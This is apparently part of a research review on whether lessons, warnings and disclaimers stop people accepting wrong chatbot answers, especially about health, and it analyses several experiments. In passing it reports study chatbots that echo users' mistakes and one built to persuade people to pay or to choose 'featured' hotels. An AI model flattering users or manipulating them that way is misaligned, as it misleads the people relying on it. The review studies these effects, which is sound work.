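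Financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. Those with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the incentive. They declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. At these rates, a person with the AI tool lost about 36 cents over the six questions and a person without it lost about 3 cents, so those with AI would still have done much better to decline every question.

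The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as summaries now appear above search results. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

These experiments measured overreliance in unusually bad conditions, because almost every AI answer was wrong. They therefore do not show how people would have treated right answers, and discernment cannot be calculated. GPT-5.5 and other recent models got many of the same questions right. Someone used to chatbots that usually answer such questions correctly would have had good reason to trust this one, and trusting a better model would have raised their score. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest testing whether teaching people how models fail would make them more willing to say that they don't know.

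### Habitual users

People who already depend on chatbots may be worse at noticing errors. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people a patient's original hospital discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. Half saw a faithful version, and half saw one with deliberate errors in critical medical details. The version with errors had three altered passages in the first experiment, with 338 students, and six in the second, with 563 online workers. The correct text was on the same screen, so participants could have found every error by comparing the two.

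Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale and reported how dependent they were on generative AI. In the second experiment, participants of average dependency trusted the faithful version about 0.20 points more than the altered one. Each extra point of dependency reduced that difference by about 0.46 points, so it disappeared at less than half a point above average. Dependency also weakened the effect of accuracy in the first experiment. Printing the key passages in bold made no difference in either experiment, even though the bold text covered all six errors in the second.

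Ahmed and colleagues randomised the errors and the bold type but not how much participants depended on chatbots, so these results can't show that heavy use makes people less careful. People less inclined to check things may simply use chatbots more. In the second experiment, two of the four trust questions asked about AI tools in general rather than the document. The study also did not measure whether anyone would have followed the altered instructions.

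### What people think produces the answers

How people react when a chatbot's answers vary probably depends on how they think it works. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and asked some of them to draw how it produced a reply. Four had only a vague idea, and one of them described it as a kind of magic. Eight thought of ChatGPT as a super searcher that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, gave a roughly correct account, in which a trained model produces each word in turn, partly at random.

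The interviews were about privacy, so we can only infer what these beliefs imply for repeated questions. Someone who thinks a chatbot searches for its answers would expect the same question to return much the same answer, and might blame a wrong one on a bad website. Many chatbots now do search the web, so this belief is partly true and perhaps harder to correct. Nineteen people are too few to estimate how common each belief is, and public knowledge of chatbots has probably grown since 2023.

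Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) found the same belief in a larger group that had seen the variation directly. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, 120 students who had taken one programming course described tasks in words to Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. Most of the students who gave a detailed explanation of how Codex worked described a keyword lookup, like the dictionaries they had learned to program in class. But submitting the same description twice could produce two different programs, which a lookup can't explain. Students found this frustrating, as they were used to errors that stay the same until someone fixes them. Nearly three quarters of the students had heard of Codex or a similar system, but that clearly wasn't enough to teach them how it worked.

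Experience can change how people explain a strange answer. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people interact with ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense. Those who had studied computer science or used such models regularly took the nonsense for an error. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, and some saw it as alien or even hostile. Nonsense is much easier to spot than a plausible wrong answer, so ordinary variation may provoke weaker reactions. Still, a novice told only that chatbots are unpredictable could be alarmed.

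Catching a mistake does not necessarily make people use a chatbot less, either. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students' ChatGPT histories. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor they examined that a student would use it more the following week. Students who stay long enough to get an apology may already be more committed users. But students who often reworded their requests or showed signs of frustration were more likely to stop using ChatGPT, so its response to a complaint may have mattered more to students than the original error.

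## Does a lesson on how language models work stop people accepting wrong answers?

Experiments outside health have not shown that a lesson on how language models work stops people accepting wrong answers, though few tested this directly. Of the experiments on chatbot lessons below, only one reports how often people accepted both right and wrong answers, with and without the lesson, and it had 36 participants. The others measured related outcomes, such as whether people noticed a contradiction, improved a poor question or gave in to persuasion.

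### Reading about next-word prediction

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read about how it predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt, what mistakes it makes (with screenshots of real errors) and how to use it sensibly. On average, they spent 3.4 minutes longer reading than the 17 students in the control group.

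Each student then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students either accepted the solution or picked from four other answers. Some of the wrong solutions contained errors that a reader could catch without solving the puzzle. For a puzzle about a faulty scale, GPT-4o calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams and then named the wrong object as the heaviest. Nineteen of the 36 students accepted this solution.

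| | Control group | Lesson group |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (H) | 80.9% (55 of 68) | 63.2% (48 of 76) |
| Wrong solutions accepted (F) | 55.9% (38 of 68) | 48.7% (37 of 76) |
| Discernment (H − F) | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The control group behaved almost exactly like the invented control group in the first section. The real lesson did worse than invented lesson A, which lowered both acceptance rates equally. Among students who took the real lesson, the acceptance rate was 7 percentage points lower for wrong solutions and 18 points lower for right ones. By the break-even rule, a lesson with these effects helps people judge more answers correctly only if more than about 71% of the answers are wrong. If a chatbot were wrong one time in twenty, people with these acceptance rates would judge 63% of its answers correctly after the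 lesson and 79% without it.

Students who rejected a wrong solution usually did not find the right one. In 69 such rejections, they chose the right answer 22 times, and guessing among the four options would have produced about 17. Of the 17 students who rejected the solution with the negative weight, two solved the puzzle. Because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list of options, a student who rejected a right solution could not then choose the right answer. If rejecting a wrong solution led to the right answer equally often in both groups, the lesson group solved about 40% of the puzzles and the control group about 47%.

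### What 36 students can show

The difference in right solutions accepted is statistically significant (p = .025), but it amounts to about 14 more rejections than the control group's rate would have produced. The difference in wrong solutions accepted is not significant. Puppart and Aru report a one-sided p-value of .236, which counts only chance differences in the hoped-for direction. Their test statistic gives about .47 in the usual two-sided test, which is the kind that produced the .025.

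With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise. That range is too wide to conclude that the lesson doesn't work, or even that any effect is probably small, as Puppart and Aru suggest. The fall in discernment is just as uncertain. Puppart and Aru did not test it, but if students' acceptance of right solutions was unrelated to their acceptance of wrong ones, the plausible range would run from a loss of about 35 points to a gain of about 15.

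Puppart and Aru's exclusions may have exaggerated the lesson's effect on caution. They dropped five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, but they couldn't screen the control group the same way because it had no comparable text. If careless readers tend to accept whatever they see, removing them only from the lesson group would make that group look more cautious than it was.

Extra caution alone could explain the result. Puppart and Aru doubt that students just became averse to ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced overreliance too, but overreliance did fall a little. Under the bell-curve model, students with the same increase in caution but no change in judgement would have accepted about 70% of the right solutions and 42% of the wrong ones. The actual figures each differ from these by about five solutions out of 76.

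The time students took also fits this explanation. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru connect with slower, more analytical thinking. But students who spent longer on the right solutions also accepted fewer of those, so slower students seem to have rejected more solutions of both kinds. The lesson also did not make students noticeably slower.

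In the lesson, students read that ChatGPT may give different answers to the same question, some of them wrong, and that it helps to ask several times in slightly different words. But during the test they had only screenshots and could not ask ChatGPT anything. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people who learn that answers vary catch more errors by asking again.

### General and specific lessons

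Two earlier experiments had more encouraging results, according to Puppart and Aru's summary. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short text warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, which reduced overreliance. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*, Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute text and found less overreliance and underreliance.

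The length of the lessons probably doesn't explain the difference, since all three took only a few minutes. Their content may matter more. Chiang and Yin taught people when to be suspicious, so those who could recognise unfamiliar data had a reason to doubt some recommendations and trust others. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic and that its errors come unexpectedly. Every puzzle in the test involved maths or logic, so the warning applied equally to right and wrong solutions.

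This explains Morrill and Noetel's result less easily, because their text was meant to improve AI literacy in general. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Morrill and Noetel also tested university students. With 36 participants, Puppart and Aru's experiment could easily have missed a benefit that the earlier ones detected.

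### Hearing about sampling in a video

A much larger experiment tested lessons that mentioned sampling only briefly. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long, presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The narrator of the machine video explains next-word prediction and sampling, and adds that the same input can lead to different responses. The narrator of the tool video recommends asking again if an answer is unsatisfactory, because the model writes partly at random. The companion video leaves this out and compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend.

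In August 2025, 604 US adults who used chatbots no more than twice a week watched one of the videos or none. They also answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, after reading a response to each question from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses gave the wrong answer. Half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones included a sentence that contradicted the answer given. A contradiction within a single response is a different kind of inconsistency from disagreement between samples.

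The videos had almost no effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta. Agreement was 75.8% without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. Puppart and Aru's students accepted 56% of all solutions after the lesson and 68% without it, a much larger difference. One possible reason is that their Estonian lesson included many examples of errors, while the machine video contains none. The videos' examples of variation are also harmless, such as a model that might complete a sentence about summer with "beach" or "mountains", or suggest running one time and biking the next. Viewers could easily see variation as a useful source of ideas without connecting it to wrong answers.

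Learning how language models work did not seem to put people off them either. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, Chen and colleagues found that those who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video, by half a point on a seven-point scale. The companion video led people to credit models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions. It had the same effect in the later experiment, but the people who watched it relied on Theta about as much as everyone else did.

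Across all four groups, people agreed with 70.7% of Theta's right answers and 79.7% of its wrong ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but discernment was clearly poor at best. Chen and colleagues chose questions that most people can't answer, such as whether more people have been to the moon's surface or the bottom of the Mariana Trench (it's the trench). They suspect that people's own hunches were often wrong. They did not compare the videos separately for right and wrong answers, so nobody can calculate discernment for each video from the published results.

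The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 87.3% of the coherent answers and 57.1% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with averages of 85.2% and 62.3% across all four groups. Learning about variation probably doesn't explain this, at least not fully, because the tool video also mentioned variation and did not have this effect. The machine video's explanation of next-word prediction may have mattered more.

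Noticing contradictions couldn't help people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, because contradictions were equally common in both. One right answer gives 7 seconds as the time food takes to reach the stomach, but also includes a statement that food stays in the oesophagus for around 30. The wrong version gives 30 seconds, followed by a statement that most studies find about 7. Someone who spotted the contradiction still had to guess which figure to believe. People's accuracy was 45.1% with coherent answers and 44.9% with contradictory ones. If contradictions are more common in real chatbots' wrong answers, being wary of them could improve discernment, but this experiment can't show that.

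### Practising with a chatbot

In both experiments, people judged finished answers and could not question them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) let pupils use a chatbot themselves. They ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school to teach pupils how language models write text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt if necessary.

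Two days later, these pupils and a control group who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The main analysis covers 76 workshop pupils and 40 control pupils. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out important information and were likely to produce a vague or incomplete answer.

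| | Control group | Workshop group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

This result looks more like the invented lesson B, which made people more selective. Compared with the control group, workshop pupils accepted far fewer incomplete prompts but only slightly fewer complete ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 23 percentage points for workshop pupils and 12.5 for the control group. But the evidence for greater selectivity is weak, because the difference in average d′ for prompts (0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it) could easily be due to chance (p = .150). The effect on follow-up questions was much clearer.

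Workshop pupils also seem to have been better at replacing what they rejected. In the control group, pupils' answers scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they rejected a complete prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils' answers scored 1.6 points higher. When the Estonian students rejected a solution, they could rely only on their own maths, whereas these pupils could write a better question and get another answer.

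However, Clerc and colleagues did not measure whether pupils accepted wrong answers. Their closest measure asked pupils to judge whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Workshop pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt was complete than other pupils' did, which suggests that they were better at spotting poor answers. But this comparison includes only the prompts that pupils accepted. Since the workshop also changed which prompts they accepted, the two groups may have judged different mixtures of answers.

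Which classes took the workshop also depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The improvement in scores was small, and nobody has tested whether it lasts longer than two days.

The workshop changed what pupils did but had no clear effect on any single attitude that Clerc and colleagues measured, including trust in AI. This supports measuring behaviour rather than relying on questionnaires. Pupils' attitudes to AI also didn't predict their scores.

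Practice can also improve the advice people receive. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. Training in how to write prompts made the assistant copy wrong rankings less often, but errors still carried over. People who learn to word their questions neutrally may therefore see fewer wrong answers without getting any better at recognising them.

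### Playing a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of the model. Participants first chose the next word from candidates with different probabilities, then learned to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally chose between pairs of acceptable answers to earn a reward. These steps follow the main stages of training a chatbot. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

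Afterwards, each of the 274 participants talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones as "featured". No real money changed hands. LLMimic reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42% (p = .045). When the chatbot gave no specific cause, 32.4% of the control group agreed to pay. If the reduction applied equally to all three situations, LLMimic would lower that figure to about 22%.

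People can be talked into something true or worthwhile, so being persuaded is different from accepting a wrong answer. After LLMimic, the chatbot persuaded people less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, where Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may be a drawback. LLMimic resembles lesson A in this respect. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment in how much people agreed to pay. Among those who paid anything, LLMimic participants gave more to the charity than other participants did (an average of $72, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no specific cause ($43, compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the exercise affected who refused, so they are weak evidence that people became more discerning.

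It is also unclear why the exercise worked. LLMimic participants rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but neither these ratings nor trust in AI explained who resisted persuasion. The exercise and the control group's history video each lowered trust by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. LLMimic also included material on manipulation and emotional appeals, which may have helped more than learning how models work.

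Results from a much simpler intervention suggest this is plausible. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a brief warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning roughly halved how far a chatbot shifted people's political views. It did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general. As in Chiang and Yin's experiment, people learned about a specific risk that applied to what they were about to do. But the chatbot was trying to persuade everyone, so the experiments didn't test whether the warning would also make people discount balanced information.

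### Redrawing an answer

The classroom game in Tufino (2026), *Demystifying the oracle*, is the most direct lesson on sampling among these interventions. Students play a shortened version of Twenty Questions in which the model answers yes or no to up to ten questions about an object it has supposedly chosen. Neither the prompt nor the program's memory contains an object, so the model only has to give answers that fit the conversation so far.

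When the game ends, students can go back to any question and ask it again with the same conversation before it. In an example with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a student establishes that the object is man-made and asks whether it is relatively small. The model first answers yes, and the game leads to a lamp. When the student asks the same question 16 more times, the model answers yes 14 times and no twice. The student then continues from one of the no answers, and the game leads to a car.

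Students who see this happen have good reason to stop thinking that a chatbot looks up its answers, as many of the ChatGPT users and programming students in the previous section did. But asking a few times might not show them that the answer varies. If the chance of a no is 2 in 16, someone who asks five times has about an even chance of getting yes every time.

Tufino did not measure the game's effect. The evidence consists of workshop observations and questions from teachers and students. There was no control group and no test of whether players later rejected more wrong answers. Teachers often asked how the model chose its object at the beginning, which shows how strongly they assumed the answer was fixed.

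Twenty Questions also differs from ordinary advice because there is no object to guess. Both the lamp and the car are acceptable outcomes, so students see answers vary without seeing any proved wrong. Some students asked why chatbots still solve standard physics exercises so reliably. Tufino explains that the rules of maths and physics leave much less room for variation, which makes the correct answer by far the most probable. That is often true, but a student could wrongly conclude that an answer must be right if it never changes. Models also repeat many of their errors.

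## What do such lessons change when the questions are about health?

In two randomised trials, short lessons on using chatbots for health lowered trust, and one of the lessons also made people more reluctant to ask risky questions. Neither research team tested whether the lessons led people to reject more wrong medical advice.

### Learning which questions to avoid

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a lesson they had developed with six members of the public. In late 2024 they recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university degree, a group more likely to struggle with health information. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed data from 592 of them. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, another viewed seven images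 with the same content, and the control group saw a government infographic on healthy eating.

The trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, *Evaluating educational interventions to support safe use of ChatGPT for health* (2024), describes a lesson on the risks of using ChatGPT for health, which questions are less risky, and ways to reduce the risks, such as checking several sources. The public version, Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, explains that ChatGPT often sounds confident when it is wrong, sometimes invents references and does not have the reader's full medical history. According to the lesson, readers can ask ChatGPT what a condition is or have it simplify text from a source they trust, but they should avoid asking which treatment to use, what someone's test result means or whether symptoms need a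 doctor.

Neither the registry entry nor the text of the public page mentions that the same question can get different answers. Variation was therefore probably not a main message, and the trial mostly shows what happens when people learn about ChatGPT's limits in general.

After the lesson, participants rated seven questions from 1 (definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (definitely try). Four were general, such as what gout is. The other three, which Ayre and colleagues classed as higher risk, called for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

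| | Control | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Difference between the two | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 3.14 | 3.7 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |

The animation roughly doubled the difference between higher-risk and lower-risk questions. It lowered intentions by 0.74 points for advice on a specific treatment and for whether to see a doctor, and by 0.64 points for interpreting a blood test. Intentions changed by no more than 0.2 points for any lower-risk question. Across the higher-risk questions, intentions fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a lot for a video of under four minutes.

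Trust fell by 0.59 points after the animation, but people who watched it were just as willing as the control group to ask the questions it had presented as safe. Judging by the trust scores alone, the animation would have seemed to make people generally wary, as in the invented lesson A.

### Judgement or recall?

Ayre and colleagues see the ratings as a sign that people could apply what they had learned to new situations. A simpler explanation is that participants remembered a rule and repeated it. The images gave examples of questions to "try" or "avoid", and the rating scale used the same two words. The lab's public page ends with a quiz about a relative with gout, and its "try" and "avoid" answers follow the same order as the trial's lower-risk and higher-risk questions. Someone who remembered only "don't ask for personal advice" could have produced the whole pattern of ratings without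 considering how often ChatGPT is wrong. Participants could also easily guess which ratings the researchers hoped for.

The images worked less well than the animation, which is slight evidence that people weren't just matching the test questions to examples they had seen. If they had been, the images should have worked at least as well. But the animation group had to stay on the page for the animation's full length, and the images group for only 60 seconds, so the animation group may have absorbed more.

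The most likely explanation is that people learned a rule and could apply it to clear cases. Borderline cases would have been a better test of judgement. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together might just be curious, or might be deciding whether to take them that night. In a separate survey, *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024*, Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery (2025) classed learning about a medicine's interactions as lower risk, although a wrong answer could do harm.

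The registry entry names the main outcome as "appropriate use" of ChatGPT, but Ayre and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, and only once, straight after the lesson. They acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions. Someone worried about a symptom may well ask ChatGPT about it despite having rated their intention to do so 2 out of 5.

### Do the risk categories still fit?

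A rule about which questions to ask can protect people without making them better at judging answers. If chatbots are wrong more often about personal advice than about general facts, people who stick to general facts will see fewer wrong answers, even if they are as likely as before to accept a right or wrong answer. The rule works only if chatbots are in fact wrong more often on the questions it tells people to avoid.

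Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery say that there is no consensus on which health questions are riskier and that the criteria will probably change with the technology. The lesson's content dates from November 2023 to May 2024. One of its reasons for caution, that ChatGPT lacks the user's full history, has already weakened. According to PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and says it can analyse users' medical records.

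More information has not made chatbots reliable at deciding how urgently someone needs care, though. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Xiao and colleagues found lower rates of underestimation on emergency questions about breathing, with 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. In tests by Kopka and colleagues, the best of 22 models recommended the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no more accurate overall. The studies used cases and products too different to explain the wide range of results, but all three support keeping "should I see a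 doctor?" on the list of questions to avoid.

General information still looks safer. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* (2026) covers 100 answers, 20 from each of five chatbots. None contained harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines, although some left out important points. The sample is small and covers only one disease, so it only modestly supports treating general information as lower risk.

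Test results are harder to classify. In the Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026), the physician Adam Rodman sorts health questions by traffic-light colours. Side effects and meal plans are green, and choosing between drugs is red, much as in the Australian lesson. But he rates understanding a test result as yellow, meaning that a chatbot can help if the user supplies enough background and involves a doctor. Someone who had learned never to ask a chatbot about test results would lose that help.

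### Learning about risks and their causes

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. Most of them read a series of cards, each explaining one risk of language models, with an example conversation about health and the reason the chatbot's reply was a problem. None of the participants learned a rule about which questions to ask. In one example, someone says they and their partner are thinking of starting a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

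Four groups read cards about risks that were either general or specific to health. Two of these groups first read cards on the mechanisms behind the risks, such as probabilistic generation (the random choice of words) and the difficulty of tracing where a claim came from. A fifth group of 116 people read no cards and saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. The experiment therefore compares the cards with a standard disclaimer and can't show whether the disclaimer itself had any effect.

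All participants then read the same five conversations, about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee pain and healthy eating. Zhou and colleagues had sent each question to GPT-5.2 once and used the reply unedited, so no one saw different answers to the same question.

Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the disclaimer group and 2.73 among people who had read cards (d = −0.45, just under half a standard deviation). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (p = .021), even though the general cards also used health examples. The mechanism cards seem to have lowered trust slightly further, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the main test was not significant (p = .071).

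Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .227). Explaining the mechanisms didn't detectably raise confidence either (p = .773). This study is the closest to a test of teaching people about sampling in health, and its results are discouraging. They are also weak evidence, because randomness was only one topic on the mechanism cards and participants couldn't ask a question twice to compare the answers.

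Making people more confident about when to use a chatbot is a doubtful goal. Confidence was already close to 4 out of 5 in the disclaimer group, and some of it was probably unjustified. A person could become less confident and still make better choices.

### Effects on different tasks

Participants also rated how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot and using an ordinary search engine for five kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the search engine rating from the chatbot rating, so a negative effect means the cards moved people's preference towards search.

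| Task | Effect of the cards (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about illnesses, treatments, test results or medical terms | −0.29 | .006 |
| Managing daily life with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
| Mental health support | −0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | .441 |
| Company when lonely | −0.07 | .596 |

Only the first two effects are statistically significant, but the effect on mental health support is nearly as large, so the cards may have had an effect there too. Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred a chatbot to search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cards mattered more where the main risk is a factual error, and that people value a companion for being available and not judging them.

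It is hard to tell whether the shift towards search on medical questions was good. The category includes both explaining medical terms, which the Australian lesson encourages, and choosing treatments and interpreting results, which it discourages. People may have switched to search for questions that chatbots handle badly, for questions that chatbots handle well, or for both. Search results also include forums and videos, which are not necessarily more accurate than chatbot answers.

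The participants' comments help explain why the cards lowered trust without making decisions easier. Many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but rarely said what they would check or how. One concluded that AI "can not be trusted". Another wrote that some example replies had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". That person had learned, correctly, that errors are hard to see, but may be no better at spotting the next one.

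Other participants doubted what the cards said. One objected that chatbots sometimes do give their sources, and another guessed that they got better answers than the examples because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT. A lesson that describes old or unusually bad behaviour may not convince the people who use chatbots most.

### Differences between participants

Before reading any cards, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about language models. In the disclaimer group, people who scored lower trusted chatbots more and felt surer about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers, which narrowed the gap (p = .033). Confidence rose only among high scorers, and this effect clearly differed by score (p = .001). The estimates below show the size of these changes, calculated roughly from the published averages and coefficients.

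| | Both questions wrong | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust after the cards | about −0.7 | about −0.1 |
| Change in confidence after the cards | about −0.6 | about +0.3 |

Zhou and colleagues think this suggests that the cards corrected misplaced trust among the people who understood the technology least. They may be right, but they tested understanding with only two questions, and one of them partly measured trust. It asked how to treat information from a language model, and two of the presumably wrong options described the model's answers as more trustworthy than the internet. People who trusted chatbots a great deal were likely to choose one of these, so the test itself partly creates the link between knowing little and trusting a lot.

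People who enjoyed analytical thinking less also lost more confidence after reading the cards (p = .019), but the cards' effect on trust was not clearly different for them. The effects did not vary clearly with how familiar people were with chatbots, how often they used them or how comfortable they had been asking them about health. These analyses were exploratory, and of the ten tests that Zhou and colleagues report, only the link between knowledge and confidence would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

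The Australian lesson may also have most affected people who already trusted ChatGPT. In the control and images groups, people who had trusted ChatGPT more at the start were more willing to ask higher-risk questions. Ayre and colleagues report no such difference in the animation group. They also did not find that age, gender or health literacy affected how well the lesson worked for these questions, which is encouraging for a lesson aimed at people with less education. But only 103 people across all three groups had limited health literacy, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

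### Is lower trust a correction or a cost?

Participants in Ayre and colleagues' experiment rated questions and read no chatbot answers. Those in Zhou and colleagues' experiment read five replies, none with a deliberate error, but rated chatbots in general. Nobody in either experiment had to accept or reject a specific piece of wrong advice, so discernment can't be calculated. Falling trust could come with better judgement, or with the pattern that Puppart and Aru found in Estonia, where the lesson group rejected more right solutions but hardly more wrong ones.

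Ahmed and colleagues compared people's trust in faithful and altered medical instructions, which is closer to what is needed. If half the participants in such an experiment first took a lesson, the results would show whether it lowered trust in the altered version more than in the faithful one. Asking whether people would follow each instruction would be better still.

There are good reasons to think that people's trust was too high. Readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment accepted inaccurate medical answers almost as often as accurate ones. Also, some statements on Zhou and colleagues' trust questionnaire, such as "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation", are so strong that a sensible person should disagree with them however good chatbots become. Lower scores on those items look like a correction of excessive trust.

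Besides trusting those statements less, people who had read the cards thought chatbots were less competent and were less willing to act on their advice, which is a drawback when the advice is good. In the experiment's prediabetes conversation, for example, a person with a slightly high blood sugar result and two weeks to wait for an appointment asks what prediabetes means. GPT-5.2 gives the standard explanation, mentions diet and exercise, and recommends discussing the result with the doctor. Someone who had learned to distrust chatbots might have spent those two weeks worrying. *"But it sounded confident"* notes that both misplaced trust and misplaced scepticism can harm people's health.

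The downside of such lessons could fall on people who already hesitate to ask chatbots about health. In every group of the Australian trial, people with limited health literacy were less willing than others to ask ChatGPT even lower-risk questions. They may benefit most from a plain explanation of a medical term. The lesson encouraged such questions but did not raise average intentions to ask them.

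A lesson that puts people off asking a chatbot about their health has an excellent result if they call a doctor instead, but a poor one if they do nothing. Suppose 100 people have a question about their own treatment and a chatbot would answer 20 of them wrongly. At the acceptance rates Shekar and colleagues found (95% for accurate answers and 87% for inaccurate ones), 76 people would accept right advice and about 17 would accept wrong advice. If the lesson put off 30 of the 100, chosen at random, about 5 fewer people would accept wrong advice from the chatbot, but about 23 fewer would accept right advice from it.

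Ayre and colleagues did not ask people what they would do instead of consulting ChatGPT. For deciding how urgently to seek care, a search engine may be an adequate substitute. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people made this decision about as well with their usual sources as with chatbots from 2024.

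## Do short warnings and disclaimers make people more careful with wrong answers?

Most people will never take a lesson about chatbots, but a company can show every user a one-line warning. In some experiments, people who read such a warning accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. In others, the warning had no effect. Several experiments included only right or only wrong content, so they can't show whether a warning helped people tell the two apart.

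### Are chatbots still adding disclaimers?

Some companies show a fixed warning near the chat box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The model may also write a disclaimer into its answer, for instance that it is an AI and can't give medical advice.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from chatbot answers by 2025. The researchers sent 500 common medical questions to models from five companies, three times each, and counted the answers with an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional. The share was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

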